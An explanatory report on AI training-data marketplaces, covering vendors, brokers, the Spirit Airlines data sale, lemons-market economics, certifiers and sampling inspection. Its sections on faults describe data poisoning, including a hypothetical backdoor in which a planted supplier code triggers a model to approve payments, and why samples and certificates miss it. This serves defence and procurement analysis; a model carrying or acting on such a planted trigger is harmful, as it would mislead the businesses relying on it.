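# Data marketplaces as a checkpoint for the provenance and integrity of AI training data

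## What is a data marketplace, and what can be wrong with the data it sells?

A data marketplace, or data exchange, is a platform or firm that brings sellers and buyers of data together and handles some of the listing, contract, payment and delivery. AI developers use marketplaces because free sources don't have all the data they need. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, most of it copied from public web pages. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model with demonstrations, ratings, practice tasks and scoring rules, and much less of this material is available on the web. Fortune (2024), in a profile of the marketplace Human Native, noted that very little of the specialised material used to train, for example, a contract-drafting model is on the public internet, so developers can get it only by licensing it.

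A developer who buys data usually did not see how it was made. Someone may have planted examples to make the model misbehave (poisoning). The answers or ratings may be wrong (mislabelling), or the seller may have passed off a chatbot's output as human work (undisclosed synthetic data). An intermediary might catch or hide these faults, and its effect may differ for each one. This report compares purchased data with data that the developer scrapes from the open web.

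### Five ways to get data

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who checks them | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open catalogue run by a cloud firm | The seller, or the cloud firm on the seller's behalf | Mostly the buyer, under the operator's listing rules | The seller, less any fee to the cloud firm |
| Broker | The original owner, then often the broker, who cleans and packages a copy | The broker, then the buyer from samples | The owner and the broker |
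| Made-to-order vendor | Nobody before the order, then the vendor | The vendor's reviewers, then the buyer | The vendor, which pays workers and subcontractors |
| Direct licence | The publisher | The publisher's editors, for readers' purposes, then the buyer | The publisher |
| Free dataset hub | The hub, which stores what users upload | Whoever downloads the files | Usually nobody |

Amazon's AWS Data Exchange and the Snowflake Marketplace are cloud catalogues where many sellers list datasets and the cloud firm handles access and billing. On Snowflake, buyers can query data that stays in the seller's account. This is convenient, but it also lets the seller keep changing the data after the buyer has inspected it.

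Brokers are more involved in handling the data. According to The Information, the startup Protege gathers material such as lab results or sports video from many suppliers, cleans it and sells access to the combined set; one of its deals covered footage from Poland's top football league. Human Native matched content creators with AI developers until the internet company Cloudflare bought it in January 2026, according to the column *Feeding AI*.

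Publishers with large archives can license their data to AI companies without a broker. Alex Duffy, who sells data to AI companies himself, writes that Reddit, Shutterstock and News Corp make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from licences. Quartz (2026) points out that individuals have no such bargaining power over their listening history or social media activity unless someone pools it with other people's, which is one reason brokers exist. Hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle are marketplaces only in a loose sense, since most of their datasets are free. They matter here because a vendor could download a free dataset and resell it.

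A firm can fit more than one of these rows. Mercor, for example, is a made-to-order vendor that also bids for company archives. In the broker and vendor rows, the first firm to check the data usually earns more if the sale goes through.

### The trade in 2026

Much of the visible money goes to made-to-order work. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write and grade training material. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced on 10 November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, and said its network had more than five million experts. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a financial document showing revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of it came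 from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems. Mercor has to pay roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which leaves a third for recruiting, reviewing and everything else.

The American vendor Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on China's AI data business. UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to the feature, one record of a user working through a task sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and one with the complete sequence of operations in a workplace task sells for about 10,000 yuan.

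Company archives are a newer product. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down failed startups, opened a platform called Asset Hub in April 2026. At launch it offered source code for sale, with email, Slack messages and internal documents in a trial version. According to a Forbes report that month, cited in heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, the firm had taken in more than a million dollars for almost 100 datasets, typically at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Those figures are consistent only if most sales were near the bottom of the range or the total was well above a million dollars. By October the count had passed 150, and the firm expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, netted about $25,000 for the code of a crypto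 startup and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data. MIT Technology Review also noted that no company has published tests comparing training on such archives with the alternatives, so buyers are still largely guessing what the archives are worth.

The purchases based on these guesses are getting larger. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October the vendor micro1 committed $1 billion over twelve months to buying company data, with financing from Citi and Hercules.

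The best-documented data sale is by Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. On 14 August, the bankrupt airline selected Google as the winning bidder for its corporate data at $10 million, with Mercor as backup at $7.5 million, according to a court notice described by PPC Land (2026). Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) lists about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats, along with audits, presentations and financial databases. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reported that the flight attendants' union objected to the sale because the privacy protections were too weak. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, after Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor review the de-identified data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17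 November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

Accounts of what Google bought differ, even with a federal court supervising the sale. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog essay, cites a November filing that counts about 1.9 billion emails, nineteen times the earlier figure. The two counts may measure different things, for example if one includes copies of the same message in several mailboxes. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026), which draws on court records, lists 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty-programme records as excluded from the sale. But Broderick's *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (2026), citing officials, reports that the sale includes booking and frequent-flyer information. The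 safeguards that Smalley describes all concern privacy, and none requires anyone to check whether the records are accurate. ITPro reported that the terms also let the buyer pass the dataset on to third parties, and each resale would put another firm between the records and the people who wrote them.

The price of data affects how much inspection is possible. Even if Google's whole payment had gone to the emails and chats in the August count, each message would have cost less than two cents, and paying a person to read them all would have cost many times the purchase price. By contrast, when one record sells for 1,000 yuan or more, a 100-yuan check adds at most a tenth to the cost.

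### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 accounting tasks, each with a worked answer and a scoring rule, to train a model for office work. Here is a long version of the route the tasks might take to reach the developer.

1. Collection. An accountant writes a task and its answer at home. Only the accountant knows for certain whether a chatbot helped. The vendor's software could log edits and time spent as the work happens, and nobody can reconstruct such a log afterwards.

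2. Subcontractor. A staffing firm recruits the accountants and forwards their work. It could confirm who they are and test their skill. Such links are common enough that Mercor's own history includes one: Scale AI once asked it for a thousand coders, according to the press feature *Feeding the machine*, and Foody decided to cut out the middleman after the recruits complained of missed pay. (An order can lose quality at each handover of this kind.)

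3. Vendor. The vendor merges the batches and converts them to one format. It could have a second accountant redo some tasks without seeing the first answers. It could also compute a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file later.

4. Broker. If the vendor kept the right to resell, a broker may offer the same set to other developers. The broker could ask for the vendor's records and inspect a sample. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* describes how this looks from the buyer's side for company archives: the buyer states its criteria, the broker proposes datasets and supplies samples, and the buyer approves or asks for alternatives. When the seller's side picks the sample, the buyer learns what the seller can produce, which may differ from what arrives.

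5. Delivery. The developer can compare hashes, look for duplicates and carry out acceptance sampling, which means judging the whole delivery by a random part of it.

6. Training run. The developer can train once with the dataset and once without it and compare the results, a test called an ablation run. Huxiu reports that Chinese model developers have begun doing this and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

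Many purchases pass through fewer firms. A made-to-order delivery often goes straight from vendor to developer, and a startup's archive reaches the broker without a subcontractor. The possible checks depend on where a firm is in the chain. Someone near the start can observe how a record was created, while the final buyer can examine only the file, its effect on a model, and any paperwork that came with it. Each additional firm adds an opportunity to check the data, but also another place where someone could alter it.

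### Three faults

The same accounting order can illustrate all three.

In a poisoning attack, a contributor might add an unusual supplier code to the invoices in 50 tasks and write answers that approve payment without the usual second signature. A model trained on the set may learn to approve any invoice with that code. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains its trigger. The contributor intends harm and has good reason to alter few records. Each altered record can look like a careless mistake, and an ablation run would probably show nothing wrong because the developer's tests do not contain the supplier code.

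Data can be mislabelled by honest mistake. For example, an accountant who uses last year's tax threshold might get 300 answers wrong, and the scoring rules would then reward the model for repeating the error. Mislabelling can affect anything from a single record to most of a dataset. Huxiu mentions that reviewers found substantive problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks that OpenAI has stopped using to test its models. Those tasks were used for testing rather than training, but practice tasks in post-training have much the same form. In principle, anyone with the skill and time to redo a task can spot a wrong label, but the usual obstacle is that person's fee.

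With undisclosed synthetic data, a contributor might paste 400 tasks into a chatbot and submit the output as their own work. The contributor does this for money and would probably be happy for the model to turn out well. The problem tends to affect everything one person or subcontractor delivers. Huxiu relays industry talk of experts lending their names to synthetic data, which would extend the problem to whole product lines. Many of the answers may be correct, so redoing the tasks does not expose the substitution. The fault lies in concealing where the data came from, because the buyer pays for human judgement and gets answers that reflect another model's tendencies. Synthetic data is not faulty in itself, and developers use it openly.

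If the developer draws 100 of the 10,000 records at random, the sample will include at least one poisoned record about 40% of the time, at least one mislabelled record about 95% of the time, and at least one record written by the chatbot about 98% of the time. The developer must then recognise the bad record, which is harder than drawing one if the record is poisoned or synthetic. The categories also overlap. A chatbot's answer can be wrong, and a poisoned answer that someone notices will look like an honest mistake, because nothing in the file shows the author's intent.

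### Provenance and integrity

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made or changed them, how, and under what rights. Integrity means the data are what the seller says they are: unaltered, correctly labelled and free of planted content. Sellers tend to treat the two as the same thing, and a buyer who has established one can easily assume the other.

The origin of the Spirit archive is about as public as a private dataset's can be, yet some of its spreadsheets presumably contain wrong formulas, as any company's do. Conversely, a table of boiling points uploaded anonymously to a free hub has no useful provenance, but a chemist with a handbook can confirm every entry. A mislabelled dataset can have a complete and accurate history, and so can a poisoned one if the poisoner is an employee working under a real name. With undisclosed synthetic data, the content may be fine even though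 the history is false.

The level of detail in a provenance record also matters. SimpleClosure advertises "verified data provenance", by which it means that every dataset comes from a real company that went through a real dissolution. That is useful, but it does not establish who wrote any particular file, and a startup that closed in 2026 may well have had an AI write much of its code. SimpleClosure also promises, in *Turn your startup assets into capital*, to de-identify sensitive information before licensing, and Google said a third party would scrub the Spirit data before delivery. This cleaning is reasonable, but it changes the records, so the buyer cannot match the delivered files to the originals by comparing hashes, and someone has to keep a record of what was changed.

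### The open web as the comparison

A developer who scrapes a web page knows its address and the time of the visit, but often nothing about its author. They have no contract, so the developer can't withhold payment or drop a supplier. Anyone can publish a page and hope that a crawler picks it up. But because the page is public, outside researchers can study it and warn others.

Buying data reverses most of this. The seller has a name and a bank account, and the buyer can demand records, inspect samples and refuse the next order. But the data are private, so few people see them, and the seller gains by making them look good. A fault may therefore be rarer in bought data than in scraped data but harder to catch. The comparison with scraped data is fairly direct for text and code. It is weaker for expert ratings and scoring rules, because the web holds few of them and the realistic alternative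 to buying them is for the developer to hire the experts itself.

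## Why might a data market fill with bad data, and when would a certifier help?

### The market for lemons

Economists' standard account of trade in goods whose quality buyers can't see comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car) but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

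Akerlof's numerical example also applies to datasets. Suppose datasets are worth between $0 and $200,000 to their owners, with values spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to an AI developer. Both sides would gain if every dataset were sold. But developers cannot judge quality, and the going price is $100,000. Owners who value their data at more than that keep it. The remaining datasets are worth an average of $50,000 to their owners and $75,000 to developers, who stop paying $100,000. If the price drops to $75,000, more owners withdraw, and the average dataset on offer is worth about $56,000 to a developer. At any price, the average dataset on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to developers, so those who understand the situation buy nothing. This withdrawal of sellers with good data is called adverse selection, and here it eliminates an average gain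 of $50,000 per dataset.

The example fits some data sales better than others. Selling a car means giving it up, but a company can sell a copy of its archive and keep the original, and a bankrupt firm has little use for its archive anyway. Such sellers have no strong reason to hold back good data. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a market of this kind, where a seller's costs and alternatives don't depend on quality. No sellers leave the market, and good and bad goods sell at the same price, based on average quality.

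Made-to-order work is closer to Akerlof's case because the vendor has to pay for quality on every task. Suppose a careful accounting task costs a vendor $60 to produce and is worth $100 to the developer, while a chatbot's version costs $5 and is worth $20. If 60% of the tasks on the market are careful, a developer who can't tell them apart will pay up to $68. At that price, the careful vendor earns $8 per task and the vendor selling chatbot output earns $63. Once the careful share falls below half, the careful vendor loses money on every task and leaves, and the price drops to $20.

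In both examples, buyers know the average quality of the goods on offer but not the quality of any one item, so they pay less and the market shrinks. If buyers overestimate the average, they keep paying, and the market can stay large while it fills with bad goods.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Guarantees and brand names work mainly because buyers eventually notice defects, and can then claim on the guarantee or stop buying the brand. Akerlof also mentioned shoppers in Indian bazaars who had to pick out stones that had been deliberately added to their rice and matched to the grains in colour and shape. This is fairly close to data poisoning, except that buyers will find any stones they missed when they eat the rice.

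### Why data are harder to judge than cars or rice

Buyers cannot easily inspect data before paying for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. This is known as Arrow's paradox. If a seller shows a developer the whole dataset, the developer could copy it without paying. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) describes how, in practice, buyers go by the seller's description and often ask for a sample.

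The paradox is milder for a large dataset than for a secret formula. A sample of 100 records out of 10,000 gives away only 1% of the data and can still expose a lot of wrong answers. The paradox is worse for the ablation run, which needs the whole dataset and leaves the developer with a model already trained on it. A broker could avoid this by running the comparison on its own machines and giving the developer only the scores, if the developer were willing to hand over a model and its tests.

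*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market for finished models, which buyers can test before they pay, without taking them away. Sellers still cheat some of the time, but less often when the test is more accurate or costs the buyer less. A cost-effective test leaves both sides better off.

Faults in data may also stay hidden after use. Economists use the term "credence good" for something the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair that may never have been necessary. Of the three faults, wrong labels are the most likely to show up in use, because they tend to lower a model's scores. Undisclosed synthetic data might do no visible damage, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

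Finally, data are easy to copy, so a vendor can deliver the same bad file to every developer who orders it, whereas a dealer can cheat only one customer with a bad car. But copying also means that one check can serve every buyer of a dataset. A certifier is a third party that checks sellers or their data and tells buyers the result. If 20 developers would each spend $10,000 on checking the same dataset, a certifier they all trusted could do the work once and save them $190,000. The certifier could also inspect every record under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a verdict, so the seller would not have to show the data to potential buyers.

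### Who pays the certifier?

If the seller pays, the certifier may find it profitable to reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses markets in which a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether the goods pass some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

Celik and Strausz work through an extreme version in which the certificate is blank. In their example, sellers' chances of having a high-quality good are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers who know nothing more pay 0.25 (in units where a high-quality good is worth 1). The certifier offers the blank certificate for 0.25. Buyers assume that anyone without one is the worst possible seller and pay them nothing extra, so everyone else buys the certificate. Buyers learn nothing about the certified goods, and the sellers' entire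 income goes to the certifier. This result depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified sellers in the first place, because sellers wouldn't need a certificate if nobody expected one.

Celik and Strausz also distinguish two things a certifier can do. It can get sellers to reveal what they already know, by offering certificates at different prices and making each seller's choice public, or it can run tests that produce new information. They find that a monopoly certifier does the first completely but too little of the second. A vendor that used a chatbot knows it did, so a well-designed menu of certificates might reveal that. But a vendor is often unaware of an honest mistake or a contributor's backdoor, and finding those takes the new tests that a monopolist undersupplies. Letting sellers choose the test may not help either, because DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design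 and Minimum Standards*, expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such a market.

Credit ratings are the best-known case of sellers paying. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the firms that issue the bonds pay for the grades. Senator Carl Levin told a US Senate hearing on the 2008 financial crisis that 93% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 with the top grade had since fallen to junk status, along with 91% of those issued in 2007 (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). One S&P analyst wrote of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Another cause was that the agencies had little data on how the new types of mortgage would perform. Anyone certifying a new type of training data would start with the same problem.

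Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition among rating agencies seems to have had the opposite effect, because a seller who can choose between certifiers can pick a lenient one. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, was looking into this "ratings shopping" in private credit.

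Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, measured the bias more cleanly by going back to 1974, when S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. Until 1974 Moody's gave the same bonds higher grades than S&P did, and afterwards S&P's grades rose to match. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. So the bias was real but modest. Charging issuers may even have had a benefit, since agencies that did so became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default, according to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014).

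*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that found a much larger bias and a way to reduce it. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had engineers re-measure a fifth of the readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more accurate in the plants that did not pay them directly.

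The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from changing who paid. For example, the new fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of a proper audit (about 40,000), while the old average of 24,000 did not. Re-measuring works for pollution because a second engineer can test the same chimney, and it should work for labels because a second accountant can redo a task. But a second inspector would probably miss a backdoor that the first one missed.

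Simpler reforms look less promising. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier who must charge the same fee whatever the verdict can earn as much as before by issuing vaguer certificates. Charging buyers instead of sellers might not work either. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, examined private ratings that American life insurers pay for on bonds they own. Insurers can hold less capital against better-rated bonds, so they gain from a generous grade. Drexler and Polacek estimate that the private grades were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds. A developer who wanted a data certificate mainly to show to a regulator would have a similar reason to prefer a generous verdict. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certificates bought by sellers can be more informative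 than those bought by buyers, because buyers also learn something when a seller chooses not to get one.

### The Data Credit Guarantee Organization

*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, by a group in Japan (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026), proposes a certifier specifically for data, the Data Credit Guarantee Organization, and simulates its effect on a market. The organisation would act as a kind of notary, without storing or selling data. Its certificates would be valid across many marketplaces, so a seller would not have to prove the same things again at each one. The paper divides trust in data into four layers, and the last column of the table applies each layer to the faults discussed earlier.

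| Layer | What the certifier would establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The seller and buyer exist and have authority to trade the data | A genuine vendor can deliver careless work |
| Data authenticity and integrity | The delivered file matches the original and nobody has altered it since | The original may already contain wrong or poisoned records |
| Rights | Which uses the licence allows, such as AI training or resale | A fully licensed dataset can be full of errors |
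| History | Who acquired, processed and passed on the data, and when | The log may begin after a contributor has used a chatbot |

In this scheme, integrity means only that a dataset matches what the vendor registered. A dataset with 300 wrong answers passes if the vendor registered those same answers. Mano and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate cannot guarantee correct content.

Mano and colleagues base their simulation on an economic model of medieval fairs, in which merchants consulted a third party's list of cheats before trading. The simulated market has 100 sellers and 200 buyers. About 30% of the sellers always deliver fraudulent data and the rest never do. A good dataset is worth v = 1 to the buyer, the price is p = 0.4, and a fraudulent dataset causes a loss of L = 2 on top of the price. In each round, every active buyer picks a random seller not on its blacklist. A buyer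 who receives fraudulent data notices only 30% of the time. Each round, 2% of the sellers and buyers leave and newcomers replace them.

Buyers take part if they expect to gain. If r is the share of data that a buyer believes to be fraudulent, and c is the certifier's fee, the condition is

(1 − r)v − rL − p − c > 0, which is the same as r < (v − p − c)/(v + L).

Without a certifier there is no fee, so the threshold is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The true share of fraud is 0.3, so buyers would be better off not buying. But they notice only 30% of the fraud, so the average buyer estimates a fraud rate of about 0.09 and expects to gain 0.33 per purchase. The actual result is an average loss of about 0.3. Participation settles at 74%, presumably because some buyers notice fraud early and give up. The others keep buying at a loss, so a market can fill with bad data without shrinking much.

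The certifier adds a fraud record that all buyers share, identity checks that stop an expelled seller from returning under a new name, and an inspection before each sale that catches 90% of fraud. The buyer pays 0.05 per purchase for this, so the best possible payoff is 0.55. Mano and colleagues ran each version of the market 30 times and also removed the identity checks and the pre-sale inspection in turn.

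| Market | Buyer's payoff per round | Fraudulent share of purchases | Buyers harmed per fraudulent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | −0.21 | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| Full certifier | +0.54 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Certifier without identity checks | +0.48 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Certifier without pre-sale inspection | +0.51 | 1.4% | 3.0 |

Identity checks are included because a cheat can often open a new online account for next to nothing, a problem economists call cheap pseudonyms. The table uses an assumed 20% chance that an expelled seller returns. If every expelled seller returns, the payoff without identity checks falls to 0.30 and the fraudulent share rises to 4.1%. How much this matters depends on who is cheating. A vendor valued at $20 billion is unlikely to reopen under another name, but one of its contractors easily could.

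Removing the pre-sale inspection barely changes the buyer's average payoff, but each fraudulent seller then harms three buyers, more than in a market with no certifier. The shared blacklist leaves only about 70 sellers for 200 buyers, so each seller, including the few fraudulent ones not yet caught, has nearly three buyers on average. Because data can be copied without limit, a fraudulent seller can supply all of them in the same round.

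### Would sellers join, and could they leave?

In a second simulation, sellers decide whether to join, and they copy whichever of their peers earn more. Certified data sell for 0.10 more, and the seller pays a fee of 0.05 per sale. Membership among honest sellers settles at 68%, the fraudulent share of purchases falls from 29.5% to 2.1%, and the buyer's payoff rises from −0.29 to +0.39. Honest sellers' average profit rises from 0.40 to 0.69, but certified sellers earn 0.99 and uncertified honest ones only 0.03.

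That gap gives the certifier a lot of power. When Mano and colleagues raised the seller's fee from 0.05 to 0.20, membership stayed at 68%, even though certified sellers earned 0.39, slightly less than honest sellers earned before the certifier existed. Sellers stayed because buyers hardly bought from uncertified sellers. This is similar to the blank-certificate result, except that here the certificate carries information. Mano and colleagues conclude that someone would have to regulate the fee, because competition would not hold it down.

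The scheme also needs enough early members to survive. It starts with 5% of sellers as members, and in 2 of the 30 runs it died out because those members left the market by chance before others had copied them. If at least 5% of sellers are replaced each round, the scheme usually dies out. Heavy fraud makes recruitment harder too. With 60% of sellers fraudulent, only 23% of honest sellers join, 26% of purchases are still bad, and buyers lose 0.28 per round, compared with 1.18 without the certifier. Certification therefore spreads least in the markets where buyers need it most, and Mano and colleagues suggest registering large providers in advance.

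### If the checks before and after the sale both fail

Mano and colleagues say that the simulation's numbers do not come from a real market, and they claim only to show which factors matter and in which direction. They are not neutral about the scheme. Mano works for EverySense Japan, which runs a data-trading service, and Sugiyama works for the Data Society Alliance, which has advocated the certifier. The government programme backing the project also supported the study. The basic arithmetic is correct, since a loss of about 0.29 per purchase with 74% of buyers taking part comes to −0.21, but the assumptions deserve more suspicion.

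The simulation's most generous assumption concerns the pre-sale inspection. The proposed certificates can expose a forged origin or an altered file, but they are not designed to detect incorrect content. Yet the simulated inspection stops 90% of all harmful data, whatever is wrong with it. Mano and colleagues leave the distinction between forged and erroneous data to future work. The certifier is also assumed to be incorruptible, even though in the voluntary version it earns a fee on each sale and so loses income whenever it expels someone. Prices are fixed, which rules out Akerlof's spiral.

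Another weakness is that the sensitivity tests vary one number at a time. The buyer's payoff stays between 0.53 and 0.55 if either the inspection or buyers' ability to notice fraud after the sale gets worse, because the other safeguard still works. Buyers still notice 30% of the fraud and share what they find when the inspection is useless, and the inspection still catches most cheats at their first sale when buyers notice nothing.

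A backdoor could defeat both safeguards together, since neither the inspector nor the developer knows the trigger. Suppose nobody ever detects anything. The blacklist stays empty, 30% of purchases are bad, and every buyer believes the fraud rate is zero and keeps buying. The payoff per round is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.05) + 0.3 × (−2 − 0.4 − 0.05) = 0.385 − 0.735 = −0.35.

Without the certifier, equally blind buyers would get −0.30. The difference is the fee, which has bought them nothing.

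However, this happens only when the failure is nearly total. Suppose the inspection is useless but buyers notice 5% of bad purchases. By a rough calculation from the model's rules, a cheat then survives for about seven rounds, the fraudulent share settles near 6%, and buyers earn about +0.38. If buyers notice only 1%, the fraudulent share is about 17% and buyers roughly break even. A shared record with firm identities can therefore make up for very weak detection. It may work against wrong labels, since someone can usually find a few by redoing the work.

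A shared record would work less well in a real market than in this calculation. The simulated cheats cheat every time, and a single discovery expels them permanently. A real vendor delivers the work of many contributors, most of it honest, and would survive one bad batch. To share the record, developers would also have to tell their competitors that they had bought bad data.

Assuming that 30% of sellers are fraudulent is too pessimistic for poisoning, which is presumably much rarer than careless work. If one seller in 100 delivers an undetectable backdoor, the buyer's payoff is 0.55 − 0.01 × (1 + L), or 0.52 with the default loss of 2. The payoff is negative only if L is above 54, meaning that one backdoor does more than 54 times as much damage as a good dataset is worth. A model that sometimes approves a bad invoice may never do that much damage, but one that controls a large company's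 payments might. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the certifier would not reduce this risk.

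## How do wrong labels get past a buyer's inspection?

### An order for 100,000 answers

Developers rarely check a whole delivery, and a vendor who can guess which part they will check can neglect the rest. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade in training data, describes a case where this seems to have happened. A leading AI developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The order passed through three layers of intermediaries before anyone wrote an answer.

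| Who | Received per item (yuan) | Kept per item (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 | about 20 |
| Regional subcontractor | 30 | 15 to 18 |
| Campus agents and organisers of part-time work | 12 to 15 | 9 to 13.5 |
| Students | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |

The students got 3% to 6% of what the developer paid. A student would have had to finish 10 to 20 legal or medical items an hour to make 30 yuan. Large developers can usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the outsourcing firms did the first 5% with great care and used scripts to fill in the other 95%.

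The account is second-hand (Z Finance credits the outlet Silicon Star) and names none of the firms, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The pattern also appears outside text data. *数采商眼里的具身智能* (黄, 2026) describes a trade in robot training data where prices keep falling and firms subcontract the work layer after layer.

### What a random sample would have caught

Suppose a share f of the records is faulty, and an inspector who sees a faulty record recognises it with probability q. One randomly chosen record then exposes a fault with probability fq and fails to do so with probability 1 − fq. If the buyer checks n records, they all fail to expose a fault with probability (1 − fq)^n. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

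1 − (1 − fq)^n.

This table gives the result for a random sample of 100 records.

| Share of faulty records | Inspector recognises 90% | Inspector recognises 50% | Inspector recognises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| 3% | 94% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 36% | 22% | 5% |

In the Chinese order (first row), even inspectors who recognised only one scripted answer in ten would almost certainly have found some in a random sample of 100. In a 3% check, which covers 3,000 items, the scripted answers would have had an even chance of going unnoticed only if inspectors recognised about one in 4,000 of them. The trick therefore works only if the vendor can predict the sample. Perhaps the developer checked the first files to arrive, or let the vendor pick the examples.

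Another possibility is that someone at the developer did not want to find the fault. According to Z Finance, some suppliers privately promise shares or a cut of the revenue to people who influence purchasing. Random sampling won't help if the person who reads the results favors the supplier.

Otherwise, the developer can easily fix this by waiting for the whole delivery, recording a hash of every file so that the vendor cannot swap any unnoticed, and only then randomly choosing which records to inspect.

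The 3% row matches the 300 wrong answers in the earlier accounting example, and the 0.5% row matches its 50 poisoned records. Comparing the two rows shows how weak sampling is against rare planted examples. The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the inspector relies on the same outdated tax threshold as the accountant, q is zero for that error, and a larger sample doesn't help.

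Nearly every large dataset has a few bad records, so the buyer also needs a limit for deciding when to reject a delivery. *高质量数据集需求清单*, a Beijing city government list of wanted datasets, sets an overall defect rate of 2% for one robot dataset and an accuracy of 99% for another. A third entry specifies only qualities such as high consistency and accurate grasping, which would be hard to enforce.

To test a 1% limit on errors, a buyer could check 299 random records and accept the delivery only if all of them are right. If inspectors recognise every error, a dataset with 1% errors would pass about 5% of the time, but one with 0.5% errors, well within the limit, would fail 78% of the time. A fairer test would accept 95% of deliveries with 0.5% errors and reject 95% of those with 1%. This requires checking about 3,100 random records and allowing up to 22 errors. Since 3,100 records is about 3%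 of the Chinese order, a developer checking 3% to 5% was already checking enough records, but the wrong ones.

### Hidden questions and second opinions

Sampling catches wrong labels only if the inspector can recognize them, and expert inspectors are expensive. Vendors therefore also check the workers. One method is to mix in questions whose answers the vendor already knows and see who gets them wrong. This quickly exposes people who answer at random, but it is worse at finding people who are usually right. Someone who gets 10% of tasks wrong will answer all of ten hidden questions correctly about 35% of the time. Workers who share a group chat can also warn each other about questions that keep coming back, and a script that gets its answers from a good chatbot may pass easily. The vendor's answers to the hidden questions can also be wrong.

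Questions that the developer plants in the original order test every layer down to the students, but if a subcontractor plants them, the developer has to trust the subcontractor's report of the result.

A second method is to give several people the same task and compare their answers. This catches mistakes that differ from person to person, but misses mistakes they share. Two accountants using the same outdated handbook can give the same wrong answer, and so can two contributors who paste the task into the same chatbot.

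Annotators may also agree because they are all following a bad instruction. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined two published codebooks, the written rules for choosing labels. Both contained vague or conflicting rules, and fixing those rules reduced the errors that AI annotators made on new documents. The buyer often writes the instructions, so the fault in such cases may be the buyer's, and replacing the vendor would not fix it.

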